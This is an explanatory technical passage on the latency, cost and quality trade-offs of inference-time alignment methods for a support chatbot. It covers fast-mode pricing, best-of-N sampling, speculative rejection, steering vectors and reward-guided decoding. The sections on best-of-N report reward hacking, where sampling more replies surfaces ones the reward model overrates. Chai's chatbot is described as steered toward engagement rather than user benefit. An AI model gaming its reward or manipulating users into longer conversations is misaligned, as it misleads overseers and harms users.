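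The price of Anthropic's fast mode has fallen quickly. When it launched in February 2026, fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal price, as Willison (2026) reported in *Claude*. (A launch discount halved this for about the first nine days.) By November 2026, fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 offered the same advertised speed-up for $8 and $40, twice the standard $4 and $20 on Anthropic's *Pricing* page. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page also lists fast mode at twice the standard price for its most capable generally available model.

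OpenAI sells a similar fast mode, also at twice the standard price, and a faster tier called Ultrafast. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced Ultrafast in August for GPT-5.6 Sol, with speeds of up to 750 tokens per second, or 14 times the standard speed. It ran on Cerebras chips, which get around the bandwidth limit by avoiding ordinary memory. Each chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, according to Er (2026) in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*. The model's layers are spread over several wafers, and the weights stay in place. In October the tier also became available for GPT-6 Astra on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, at up to 8 times the standard speed, according to Harris (2026) in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*.

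The following prices are in dollars per million tokens. The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list of November 2026.

| Service | Input / output | Multiple of standard price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, batch | $2 / $10 | 0.5 | No immediate reply |
| Claude Opus 5.5, standard | $4 / $20 | 1 | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast | $8 / $40 | 2 | Up to 2.5 times |
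| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | $16 / $80 | 2 | Up to 2.5 times |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, batch | $4 / $20 | 0.5 | No immediate reply |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard | $8 / $40 | 1 | Standard |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fast | $16 / $80 | 2 | Up to 2.5 times |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast | $24 / $120 until 28 February 2027, then $48 / $240 | 3, then 6 | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | $60 / $300 | 6 | Up to 8 times |

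If the assistant uses Claude Opus 5.5, with 2,000 input and 300 output tokens per reply, a thousand replies cost $7 in batch, $14 at standard speed and $28 in fast mode, before any discount for cached prompts. Batch processing is unsuitable for live chat, but it makes testing a method on old conversations or generating training data cheaper. OpenAI also offers options between batch and standard, with 30% off background requests that can take up to two hours and 40% off those that can take up to eight.

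Customers who pay for faster responses may still get slow ones. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises large customers more than 80 tokens per second from GPT-5.6 Sol "99%" of the time, but OpenAI calculates this from the median request in each five-minute period, so the promise doesn't cover the slowest requests. OpenAI's *Fast mode* guide also warns that some requests may drop to standard speed if a customer's traffic grows too quickly. As a rule of thumb, it recommends that traffic above a million input tokens per minute grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A sudden rush of customers could push the shop past that limit when it most needs the speed.

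Anthropic instead returns an error when a customer exceeds its fast-mode limit, and the customer's software can retry at standard speed. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, the two speeds keep separate prompt caches, so switching mid-conversation means processing the earlier text again. A team whose method fits the time limit only at the higher speed has to decide in advance what to do when that speed isn't available. Skipping the method may be acceptable if it only improves the tone of a reply, but not if it is a safety check.

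### What faster hardware makes possible

The assistant's first visible token normally appears after 0.5 seconds and must appear within 2, which leaves 1.5 seconds for hidden reasoning. At 50 tokens per second, the model can generate at most 75 hidden tokens in that time, or a few sentences. This limit grows in proportion to the generation speed.

A rewrite is harder to fit within a response-time limit. Suppose the model writes a full draft that the user doesn't see, then reads it and writes a corrected version, and that each call takes half a second to produce its first token. The user waits one second, plus the time it takes to generate the rest of the draft, before seeing any text.

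| Speed | Single reply complete | Hidden tokens that fit before a 2-second first token | First visible token after a hidden draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s (standard) | 6.5 s | 75 | 7.0 s |
| 125 tokens/s (2.5 times) | 2.9 s | 187 | 3.4 s |
| 400 tokens/s (8 times) | 1.2 s | 600 | 1.7 s |
| 750 tokens/s (Cerebras) | 0.9 s | 1,125 | 1.4 s |

The rewrite needs about 300 tokens per second to meet the 2-second limit on a typical request. Fast mode is too slow, but both versions of Ultrafast are fast enough. A 99th-percentile limit is stricter. The company's budget reserves only half a second for slow requests, and the hidden draft adds 0.9 seconds even at 750 tokens per second. The company would have to shorten the queue or relax the limit to use this method on every request.

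Faster decoding also doesn't speed up the rest of the system. Er reports that Ultrafast completed a benchmark of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, although its tokens can arrive up to 14 times as fast. If generation ran 14 times as fast throughout, it must have taken up about 88% of the original time, and the other 12%, spent on things like running tools and waiting for first tokens, didn't speed up. The same arithmetic applies to an alignment method that calls a slow outside classifier, because faster decoding in the main model won't shorten that call.

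Faster generation leaves time for a hidden draft but doesn't make it cheap. The draft doubles the output tokens, and each token costs six times as much at GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast price, so the shop would pay twelve times what it would pay for output at the standard price without a draft. Training the model to write the corrected version directly would avoid both increases, and would be worth the cost if the shop has enough traffic.

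## Sampling several replies and returning the best

A hidden draft delays the reply because the model has to finish the draft before it can start the reply. Best-of-N also generates text that the user never sees, but the candidate replies don't depend on each other, so a server with spare capacity can generate them all at once. A chat product loses streaming, however, because the server can't choose between replies until they are complete.

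### How the selection works

In best-of-N, the server processes the prompt once, samples N replies and returns the one the reward model scores highest. This only helps if the replies differ. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, met this problem with watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that let software recognise AI-written text. One scheme uses a secret key in place of the random numbers that drive sampling. With a fixed key, the same prompt always gives the same reply, so the researchers had to restore some randomness to use best-of-N.

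In majority voting, also known as self-consistency, the server samples N solutions, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one, so it doesn't need a reward model. This suits maths problems and multiple-choice questions but not the shop's support assistant, since two good replies to a customer rarely match word for word. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025) also describes a mixture of the two methods, weighted best-of-N, which pools the reward scores of all the replies that agree and returns the answer with the highest pooled score.

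### Diminishing returns

Let a reply's rank be the share of the model's replies to the same prompt that score lower. A single random reply is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, so its average rank is 0.5. The best of N replies has a rank below t only if all N do, which happens with probability t^N. Its average rank is therefore

N/(N + 1)

Selection also moves the output away from what the model would normally write. A reply of rank u becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected replies gives the KL divergence from the original model:

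log N − (N − 1)/N

| N | Expected rank | Gain over the row above | KL divergence, at most | Tokens for 300-token replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | – | 0 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.19 | 600 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.133 | 0.64 | 1,200 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.089 | 1.20 | 2,400 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.052 | 1.84 | 4,800 |
| 32 | 0.970 | 0.029 | 2.50 | 9,600 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 3.17 | 19,200 |

Sampling a second reply raises the expected rank of the best one by 0.167 and uses 300 more tokens, while going from 32 replies to 64 raises it by 0.015 and uses 9,600 more. Rank is relative to the model's other replies, so if they are all much alike, the best of 64 is hardly better than the average one.

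*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely replies, one better than the other. As N grows, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, which corresponds to always giving the better reply, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each possible reply is very unlikely and N isn't too large, as with long chat replies, but it can be far too high for one-word answers.

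Best-of-N comes close to the exact solution π∗ in the earlier example of a model that gives a helpful reply 10% of the time and a curt one otherwise. With six samples, the chance that at least one is helpful is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, compared with a 45% chance of a helpful reply under the exact solution with β = 1. With nineteen samples, the chance is 86%, the same as under the exact solution with β = 0.5.

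How large N needs to be depends on what the team wants best-of-N to achieve. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) puts practical values at 4 to 128, but cites work suggesting that a model may need 1,000 to 60,000 samples to compete with the best alignment training. Verma and colleagues found that watermarking made their models less truthful and either less safe or too ready to refuse, and that choosing the best of two to four replies largely reversed the damage. Those models had already had alignment training, so best-of-N only had to repair a small loss. A company that starts from a well-trained model is in a similar position.

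### Why streaming is lost

With one reply, the assistant's user sees the first word after 0.5 seconds and the last after 6.5. Even if the server generates four candidates in parallel with no slowdown, the user sees nothing until all four finish at 6.5 seconds and the reward model scores them. The first word then appears far past the 2-second limit.

Reducing N doesn't help, because two candidates take as long as four. Shorter replies would help, since a reply of about 75 tokens is complete within 2 seconds on a typical request. Faster generation would also help. At 750 tokens per second, waiting for the whole reply adds 0.4 seconds, which just fits in the half-second reserved before the first token and leaves 0.1 seconds for scoring. At 400 tokens per second, it adds 0.75 seconds, which exceeds the reserve.

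The perfect-parallel figure is also optimistic because the candidates differ in length, and the server has to wait for the longest. If lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, the longest of four replies averages 403 tokens and the longest of eight averages 442. The assistant then needs an average of about 8.5 seconds for four replies or 9.3 seconds for eight, and 99% of requests have to finish within 10 seconds. The operator could choose among only the candidates that finish by a deadline, but this would favour short replies regardless of quality.

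A busy server adds further delay, partly because decoding steps take longer, which is what pushed the shop's daytime replies to 23 seconds. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) point out in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that some candidates may also have to queue before they can start.

Scoring the candidates also adds delay. A reward model needs only a prefill pass because it generates no text, but it has to process the prompt as well as the reply. With eight candidates, an 8-billion-parameter reward model processes 8 × 2,300 = 18,400 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 0.94 seconds on an A100 GPU running at peak speed. If the server caches the shared prompt, the reward model processes only 4,400 tokens and the time falls to 0.23 seconds. Scoring each candidate as it finishes hides most of the remaining delay, because only the last one still has to be scored after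 generation ends.

Even so, parallel sampling can be faster than other ways of using extra computation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared majority voting with a single, longer solution. Both methods solved 83.3% of a set of competition maths problems, but voting was 1.6 times faster despite generating nine times as many tokens. Increasing the number of solutions from 1 to 16 improved accuracy by nearly 10%, while going on to 64 added little. The speed comparison holds only when the GPU is otherwise idle and nobody reads the answer until it is complete.

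Agents and overnight jobs gain little from streaming, so the only concerns are how much longer the slowest candidate takes and who pays for the tokens.

### Stopping weak candidates early

Much of the computation in best-of-N goes into finishing replies that had little chance of being chosen. Sun and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to break into someone's bank account. A reply that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 after its first few words and 8.19 when complete. Another, which began to explain how hackers usually start, scored −1.88 and −0.50 at the same two points. The early scores therefore ranked the two replies in the same order as the final scores.

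Speculative rejection starts with far more replies than the GPU could finish, sometimes thousands. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the partial replies and the server drops a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half. The server repeats this whenever memory fills up again, then returns the highest-scoring complete reply. On one GPU, this method reached reward scores that ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach at similar latency.

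Higher scores don't always mean better replies, so the researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the results with those of ordinary best-of-120. Averaged over three models, speculative rejection won 66% of comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 63%. On the one instruction-tuned model, speculative rejection won only 55.5%. That model writes shorter replies, which filled memory less often and so triggered fewer rounds of rejection. The shop's 300-token replies would limit the benefit in the same way.

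An operator can also prune candidates at fixed points. The shop could start eight candidates, keep the best four after 75 tokens and the best two after 150. This takes 1,200 tokens instead of 2,400 and frees places on the server for other customers, but the user still waits for a complete reply.

Pruning restores streaming only if the server commits to a single candidate early. Jacobson and colleagues mention one such method, ST-BoN, which keeps the reply whose early internal states agree most with those of the others. If the shop's server chose after 25 tokens, the first word would appear about half a second late, using up the whole reserve. But the first 25 tokens of a support reply may be little more than a greeting and an apology. Reward models also learn from complete replies, and Sun and colleagues expect the link between early and final scores to vary by prompt.

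For long reasoning problems, memory is often the main cause of delay. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden States as Early Signals* that when a GPU generates 64 long solutions at once, their caches fill its memory and the serving software has to suspend some solutions until others finish. In one test, this waiting took up about 40% of the time. Their method, STEP, drops the least promising solution whenever memory runs out. A small two-layer network, trained on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect solutions, judges each solution from the model's internal values at the end of every reasoning step.

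The following results are for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on the 30 problems of a 2025 maths competition:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 81.3% | 22,700 | 145 s |
| Majority vote of 64 | 86.7% | 1,454,300 | 1,430 s |
| DeepConf, which drops low-confidence solutions | 90.0% | 841,500 | 933 s |
| STEP | 88.3% | 1,131,500 | 675 s |

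STEP generated a third more tokens than DeepConf but still finished sooner because it avoided the waiting. The last three rows differ in accuracy by at most about one problem in 30, so the time results are more reliable. Across the models and tests, STEP cut latency by 45–70% on average compared with majority voting. The saving was much smaller where solutions were short enough to fit in memory. On graduate-level science questions, for example, the same model's time fell from 252 seconds to 223.

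Generating 64 solutions here took ten times as long as generating one, whereas Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw only a slight slowdown at 64, with solutions of at most a few thousand tokens. The number of replies that can run in parallel without much slowdown depends on their length as well as on the traffic.

### Deciding how many replies to draw

With a fixed N, the server draws as many replies to "What are your opening hours?" as to a complicated complaint. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025), which later papers call AdaBoN, instead divides a total number of samples unevenly across a group of prompts. The server first draws a few replies to every prompt and uses their scores to estimate how much each prompt would gain from more. It then allocates the remaining samples one by one to the prompt with the largest estimated gain.

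The researchers illustrate this with two prompts, one that the model answers well 95% of the time and another that it answers well 5% of the time. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts that get at least one good answer is 1.72. If the server draws 10 samples for each and then gives the other 30 to whichever prompt still lacks a good answer, the expected number rises to 1.87. In tests on real prompts, the method did as well as splitting a 20% larger budget evenly.

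This works for an overnight job, where all the prompts are available from the start. With a single live request, there are no other prompts to move samples to or from. Jacobson and colleagues point out that AdaBoN would then always use its full budget in two rounds, generating as many replies as best-of-N and taking twice as long.

Huang, Damani and colleagues make the decision before generation starts, separately for each prompt. They choose the method and the number of samples that maximise

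accuracy − λ_T × tokens − λ_L × seconds

where λ_T and λ_L are the prices the operator puts on a token and on a second of waiting. A small network predicts the accuracy from the prompt, and the token counts and times are averages from earlier runs. When waiting was cheap, the system often chose beam search, which extends several partial solutions step by step and keeps the most promising ones. Beam search was the most accurate method but also slow, because all the partial solutions have to stay in step. As the prices rose, the system switched to simpler methods and fewer samples. It gave better accuracy for the same cost than any fixed choice, though the researchers tested only a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one GPU. And since it relies on average times, it would make the same choice on a quiet night as during a rush.

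### A rule that takes the current wait into account

Jacobson and colleagues' rule responds to heavy traffic. The server draws a first batch of replies, scores them and records how long this took. The scores and the time then determine whether it draws a second batch, and how large. A slow first batch suggests that the second will be slow too, whether the cause is heavy traffic or a long prompt, so the rule doesn't need separate information about the state of the server.

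If the best reply so far has rank u, then N more replies improve the rank by an average of

EI(u, N) = N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

This is the average amount by which the best of N new replies exceeds u, counting it as zero when none of them does. The server draws again if the improvement is worth more than the replies and the time they take:

EI(u, N) > λ_gen × N + λ_lat × predicted seconds

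Suppose the best reply so far has a rank of 0.8 and the server could draw four more. The expected improvement in rank is 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.8⁵/5, or 0.066. The operator subtracts 0.001 for each reply and 0.01, or one percentage point of rank, for each second of waiting. If the second batch will take 3 seconds, the deduction is 0.004 + 0.03 = 0.034, and the server should draw it. At 8 seconds the deduction is 0.084, and the server should return the best reply it has. The break-even point is just over 6 seconds. If the best rank in the first batch is only 0.7, the expected improvement is 0.134 and the break-even point rises to almost 13 seconds.

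In practice the server has a reply's reward score but not its rank among all the replies the model might have written. Jacobson and colleagues estimate the rank from the scores in the first batch, using a predictor trained on other prompts. The next table shows what fraction of best-of-40's combined replies and waiting time the rule saves while reaching the same average rank. To combine the two, each second of waiting is converted into a number of replies.

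| How latency depends on batch size | Price of a second, in replies | Rule that ignores the measured wait | Rule that uses it | Rule that uses it and knows the true rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs nothing | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| Not at all | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Not at all | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Partly | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| Partly | 100 | −0.1% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
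| In proportion | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| In proportion | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% | 39.6% |

The 28% saving occurs only in an extreme case, where doubling the batch size doubles the time and waiting is penalized very heavily. The researchers expect a typical server to fall in the table's middle rows, where the saving is 2.6%. Both figures come from a simulation that used real reward scores, from 24 combinations of models and prompt sets, but random waiting times, which averaged 5 seconds before any adjustment for batch size. A live server would probably save less, because the simulated times varied enormously and, in the table's settings, the first batch's time predicted the second's perfectly.

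The rule also balances average costs and doesn't enforce a deadline. The assistant's first batch takes at least 6.5 seconds, so a second batch would finish after at least 13, past the 10-second limit whatever the expected improvement. The shop would have to add a hard cut-off, which would always apply to replies of this length. The rule is more useful for short outputs or for products whose users accept a wait of 20 or 30 seconds.

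### Whether more samples can make replies worse

The reward model makes mistakes, so a reply with a higher score is not always better. A larger N increases the chance of picking a reply that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examined 10,000 replies for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct replies had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect replies were often more spread out, which can put incorrect replies at the top. Suppose correct replies average a score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and equally common incorrect ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Among replies that score above 1, correct ones outnumber incorrect ones two to one. Above 4, incorrect ones outnumber correct ones by almost three to one, so best-of-N sampling with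 a large enough N will probably return an incorrect reply.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues proved how this limits best-of-N. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap between the reply it returns and a good target is at most

C/N + ε√N

Here C measures how rare the target's replies are under the original model, and ε is the reward model's typical error. Drawing more samples makes the server more likely to find a good reply, which shrinks C/N, but it also magnifies the reward model's errors. Even with the best N, the guaranteed gap shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's gap shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward model eight times as accurate therefore improves best-of-N's guarantee by a factor of four and the best possible method's by a factor of eight.

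One proposed method reaches the ideal rate by setting a threshold for each prompt and accepting replies at random, with a probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the threshold. A reply with an extreme score is then more likely, but not certain, to be returned, and drawing more samples is no longer harmful.

In their experiments, the choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of method. They ran best-of-8,192 on school maths problems with the small model Phi-3-Mini. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with taking a single reply, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%.

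Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N more favourably. (Block also co-wrote the earlier paper.) They measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which people would prefer the selected reply to an ordinary one. Reward models learn from such comparisons, and the size of a "true reward" is hard to define when nobody can observe it. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor, and the method of Huang and colleagues can be much worse.

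The two results are compatible because rare disasters affect average reward and win rate differently. One terrible reply in a thousand can greatly lower the average reward if it is bad enough, but it lowers the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Win rate is a sensible goal for a team that wants a friendlier tone. A team worried about a reply that tells a customer to mix dangerous chemicals should care about average harm, and Huang and colleagues' warning applies in that case.

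According to both papers, too large an N causes reward hacking. Sriraman and Block's simple fix is to draw N replies, take the top N/M by score and return one of them at random. With N = 64 and M = 8, the server picks at random from the best eight. Increasing N is then safe because M alone controls how strongly the server optimises for the reward model's score. Several papers consider averaging multiple reward models instead. One of them, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), calls this impractical because organisations typically train only one reward model for each domain, and earlier work found that averaging reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

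A response-time limit gives some protection against bad replies that score well, because it keeps N small. Best-of-N makes any given reply at most N times as likely as it would be with a single sample. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. It reaches the user less than 0.1% of the time with eight samples and about 32% of the time with 3,840. Early pruning makes thousands of samples practical, so a team that adopts it also needs a better reward model or a limit like Sriraman and Block's.

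### Products that sample several replies

Jacobson and colleagues cite two published cases of best-of-N or similar selection in live products. In 2023, the company behind Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters, described how it sampled several replies and returned the one that a reward model rated most engaging. These chat messages are short, so users lose little when replies aren't streamed. The reward model was trained on users' behaviour, so the method steered the chatbot towards longer conversations, which aren't necessarily better for the user. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, used a reward model to select subject lines for its notification emails. Nobody is waiting for these subject lines, which are only a few words long.

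AI companies also sell parallel sampling as a slow premium service. In 2025, Google introduced Gemini Deep Think and xAI introduced Grok 4 Heavy, which explore several lines of reasoning at once and compare or combine the results before answering. Both companies first offered these modes to subscribers on their most expensive plans. The high price covers the cost of the extra tokens, and people with a hard research or programming problem will often wait several minutes for an answer, but the shop's customers won't wait that long to find out where their parcel is.

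## Changing how each token is chosen

The shop can't stream replies if it has to choose between complete ones. A method that acts at each decoding step still allows streaming, because each token is final once the server picks it and can go straight to the customer. Such a method makes each step longer, and the shop's time limit leaves room for an extra 6.8 milliseconds per token. If the step takes 30% longer, going from 20 milliseconds to 26, a reply is complete after 0.5 + 299 × 0.026, or 8.3 seconds, instead of 6.5. The first word still appears after about half a second, and the text still arrives faster than people read, but the machine's capacity falls from 4.9 requests per second to 3.9.

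### Reshaping the probabilities

The methods that add the least computation only rework the probabilities that the model has already computed. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so a temperature of 0.5 gives 78%, 20% and 2%. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, it drops the third token. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.2, the cut-off for the original probabilities is 12%, so min-p also drops the third token. Min-p's cut-off moves with the model's confidence, rising to 19% when the top token has 95% and falling to 1% when it has only 5%.

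These rules add negligible latency because they process only one number per vocabulary entry, perhaps 100,000 in total, in a step that reads 70 billion weights.

But these methods do little for alignment. They can remove unlikely tokens that would ruin a reply, but they don't use any information about which replies are good. In the earlier example, the model gives a curt reply 90% of the time and a helpful one 10% of the time. If the first token decides between the two, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of curt replies to 99%.

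### Adding a steering vector

A steering vector changes the model's internal values before the model computes any probabilities. At one layer, the server replaces a token's vector of internal values, h, with

h + αv

where v is a direction associated with some trait or topic and α sets the strength. The simplest way to find v is to run the model on examples with and without the trait and subtract the average internal values. Developers can also train v directly, or take it from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the internal values down into thousands of more interpretable features. (Activation probes, a checking method, read the same values without changing them.)

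Adding a steering vector involves only a few thousand numbers, so it should take almost no time, and most measurements confirm this. *Dr. No* (2026) steers a model that reads images and text towards declining questions it can't answer. Steering raised the time for ten multiple-choice questions by 1%, from 839 to 847 milliseconds, and used an extra 0.5 gigabytes of GPU memory. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) also found negligible overhead for fixed vectors when two small Gemma models generated 128-token replies. More elaborate versions take longer. One uses a second network to compute a new vector for each request, which made prefill take more than three times as long but added no time to later tokens. Another recomputes the steering at every token, which slows every step.

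*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports a much larger slowdown. On one H100 with a single request, steering raised the time per token from about 10 milliseconds to about 15, cutting the speed from 100 to 67 tokens per second. The gap widened with 16 requests. A few thousand additions can't take 5 milliseconds, so the likely cause is software that interrupts the model's normal execution to insert them. The shop's time budget could absorb an extra 5 milliseconds per token, with replies complete after 8 seconds, but not a 50% increase, which would bring the time per token to 30 milliseconds and use more than the reserve. The shop would have to time steering on its own server, at its own batch size.

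The damage to the model's abilities is a bigger worry than the delay. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors that make a model bring a given concept into its replies, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and then set the steered models school maths problems. The results for Qwen2.5-32B were as follows:

| Method | Maths problems solved | General knowledge questions answered correctly |
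|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.0% | 74.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 93.4% | 63.8% |
| Vector added to every token | 6.6% | 41.1% |
| Vector added to four prompt tokens | 78.2% | 58.4% |

Across three models, adding the vector to every token cut maths accuracy by 68 to 90 percentage points. The test is severe because the concepts have nothing to do with arithmetic, and even a written instruction lowered the scores. A vector for politeness might do less harm. But reducing the vector's strength to 80% or 50% didn't remove the trade-off between resisting attacks and keeping the model's abilities.

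The last row of the table shows a gentler version, which adds the vector to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The change affects the reply through the KV cache, so decoding runs at its normal speed. On a benchmark of short prompts, this version, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, scored slightly higher than a written instruction at following the concept while answering the question (1.10 against 1.06 out of 2 on the 32-billion-parameter model). With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the written instruction was clearly better on all three models. The shop's prompts are twice that long, so it should try an instruction first. Steering has an advantage when users try to talk the model out of a behaviour, because instructions were the easiest method to override in the tests by Bao and colleagues.

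Steering can also be unpredictable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector that worked on some inputs had no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. A team therefore needs to test a vector on the full range of its customers' questions, including those unrelated to the trait the vector targets.

### Comparing two sets of probabilities

The next methods run a second forward pass at every step. Classifier-free guidance runs the same model twice, once with an instruction in the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

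score = log p_without + γ · (log p_with − log p_without)

Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary model with the instruction. Suppose an instruction to be cautious raises the probability that a reply opens with a warning from 20% to 40%. Setting γ = 2 raises it to 64%.

Contrastive decoding subtracts a second model's log-probabilities from the main model's. The second model is usually smaller and makes more of the mistakes the developer wants to avoid, so the subtraction favours tokens that are much more probable under the main model than under the second. A cut-off like min-p's keeps the subtraction from promoting tokens that are improbable under both models.

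Classifier-free guidance turns each of the shop's replies into two sequences. At night, with one customer, the time per token rises only from 12.25 to 12.5 milliseconds. During the day, 32 replies become 64 sequences, the time per token rises from 20 to 28 milliseconds, and a reply takes 8.9 seconds, which is just over the reserve. The second sequence also needs its own prefill and cache space. Placing the instruction at the end of the prompt reduces both, because the two sequences can then share the keys and values for everything before it.

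Contrastive decoding with a small second model adds less time. On the shop's two H100s, reading the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes at least 1.2 milliseconds per step.

### Guiding each token with a reward model

Neither of these methods uses a direct measure of how good a reply is. Reward-guided decoding does, and unlike best-of-N it applies the measure during generation. Chittepu and colleagues give the general rule for the next token, y_t, after a prompt x and the tokens written so far, y_<t:

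score(y_t) = log π(y_t | x, y_<t) + w · r(x, y_≤t)

Here π is the original model, r is the reward for the text including the new token, and w is the weight on the reward. Turning the scores back into probabilities multiplies each token's original probability by exp(w · r). This is the earlier formula for π∗ applied to one token at a time, with w in place of 1/β. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% and rewards of 0 and 1, a weight of 1.5 raises the second token's probability to 66%.

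The simplest version, *ARGS* (2024), takes the k most likely tokens, adds each one separately to the text, has a reward model score the k results, and keeps the token with the highest total. With k = 10, each token of the reply requires one step of the language model and ten evaluations by the reward model.

The computation this adds depends on how large the reward model is relative to the base model. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) estimates that, with the same reward model, ten candidates added 4.3 times the base model's own computation for GPT-2 Large but 0.47 times for the much larger Llama 2 7B.

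A naive implementation is far slower, because the reward model reprocesses the whole reply so far for each candidate. For a 300-token reply with ten candidates per step, it would process about 450,000 tokens, not counting the prompt. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) avoids this with a reward model that processes text only from left to right. This model can cache its earlier work, as the language model does, and process only the 3,000 candidate tokens.

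Even then, the two delays add up, because the reward model can't start until the language model has proposed its candidates, and the language model can't continue until it has the scores. Suppose the shop runs an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a separate A100. With 32 replies in progress, the reward model has to score 320 candidates per step, which takes at least 16 milliseconds. The step grows from 20 to 36 milliseconds and the reply takes 11.4 seconds, past the 10-second limit.

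### Scoring every possible token at once

A language model produces one number for every token in its vocabulary in a single pass. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, built a reward model, FaRMA, that likewise scores every possible next token in a single pass over the text so far, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on k.

This design also removes the wait between the two models. The reward model needs only the text so far, so it can run at the same time as the language model. On the shop's A100, one reward model pass for 32 replies takes about 8 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent reading weights. That fits within the language model's 20-millisecond step, so the only added delay is the time to move the scores between GPUs. If the two models ran one after the other, the reply would take 8.8 seconds.

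Rashid and colleagues compared several methods on summarising Reddit posts, using a language model and reward models of about a billion parameters each. A separate reward model graded the summaries. The speeds in the last column are the tokens generated divided by the time taken, which the paper rounds to whole minutes.

| Method | Average reward | Language model calls per reply | Reward model calls per reply | Minutes for 100 replies | Tokens per second |
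|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.98 | – | 0 | 2 | – |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 60 | 597 | 32 | 3.1 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 58 | 584 | 31 | 3.1 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 60 | 603 | 29 | 3.5 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 305 | 33 | 17 | – |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 53 | 53 | 5 | 17.8 |
| Model trained with PPO | 2.05 | – | 0 | 2 | – |

PARGS and controlled decoding score ten candidates separately, as ARGS does, but use reward models trained on unfinished text. If the unguided replies were about as long as the others, the model wrote them at roughly 45 tokens per second. FaRMA was therefore about six times as fast as ARGS but less than half as fast as unguided generation, which is unsurprising when the reward model is as big as the language model. In a second test, on dialogue, halving the reward model's size cut the time from 5 minutes to 3 but also removed much of the improvement in reward.

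PPO, a standard way to train a language model against a reward model, achieved the same reward as FaRMA with no slowdown. This comparison makes guidance hard to justify for a product with a fixed goal and enough traffic to recoup the cost of training.

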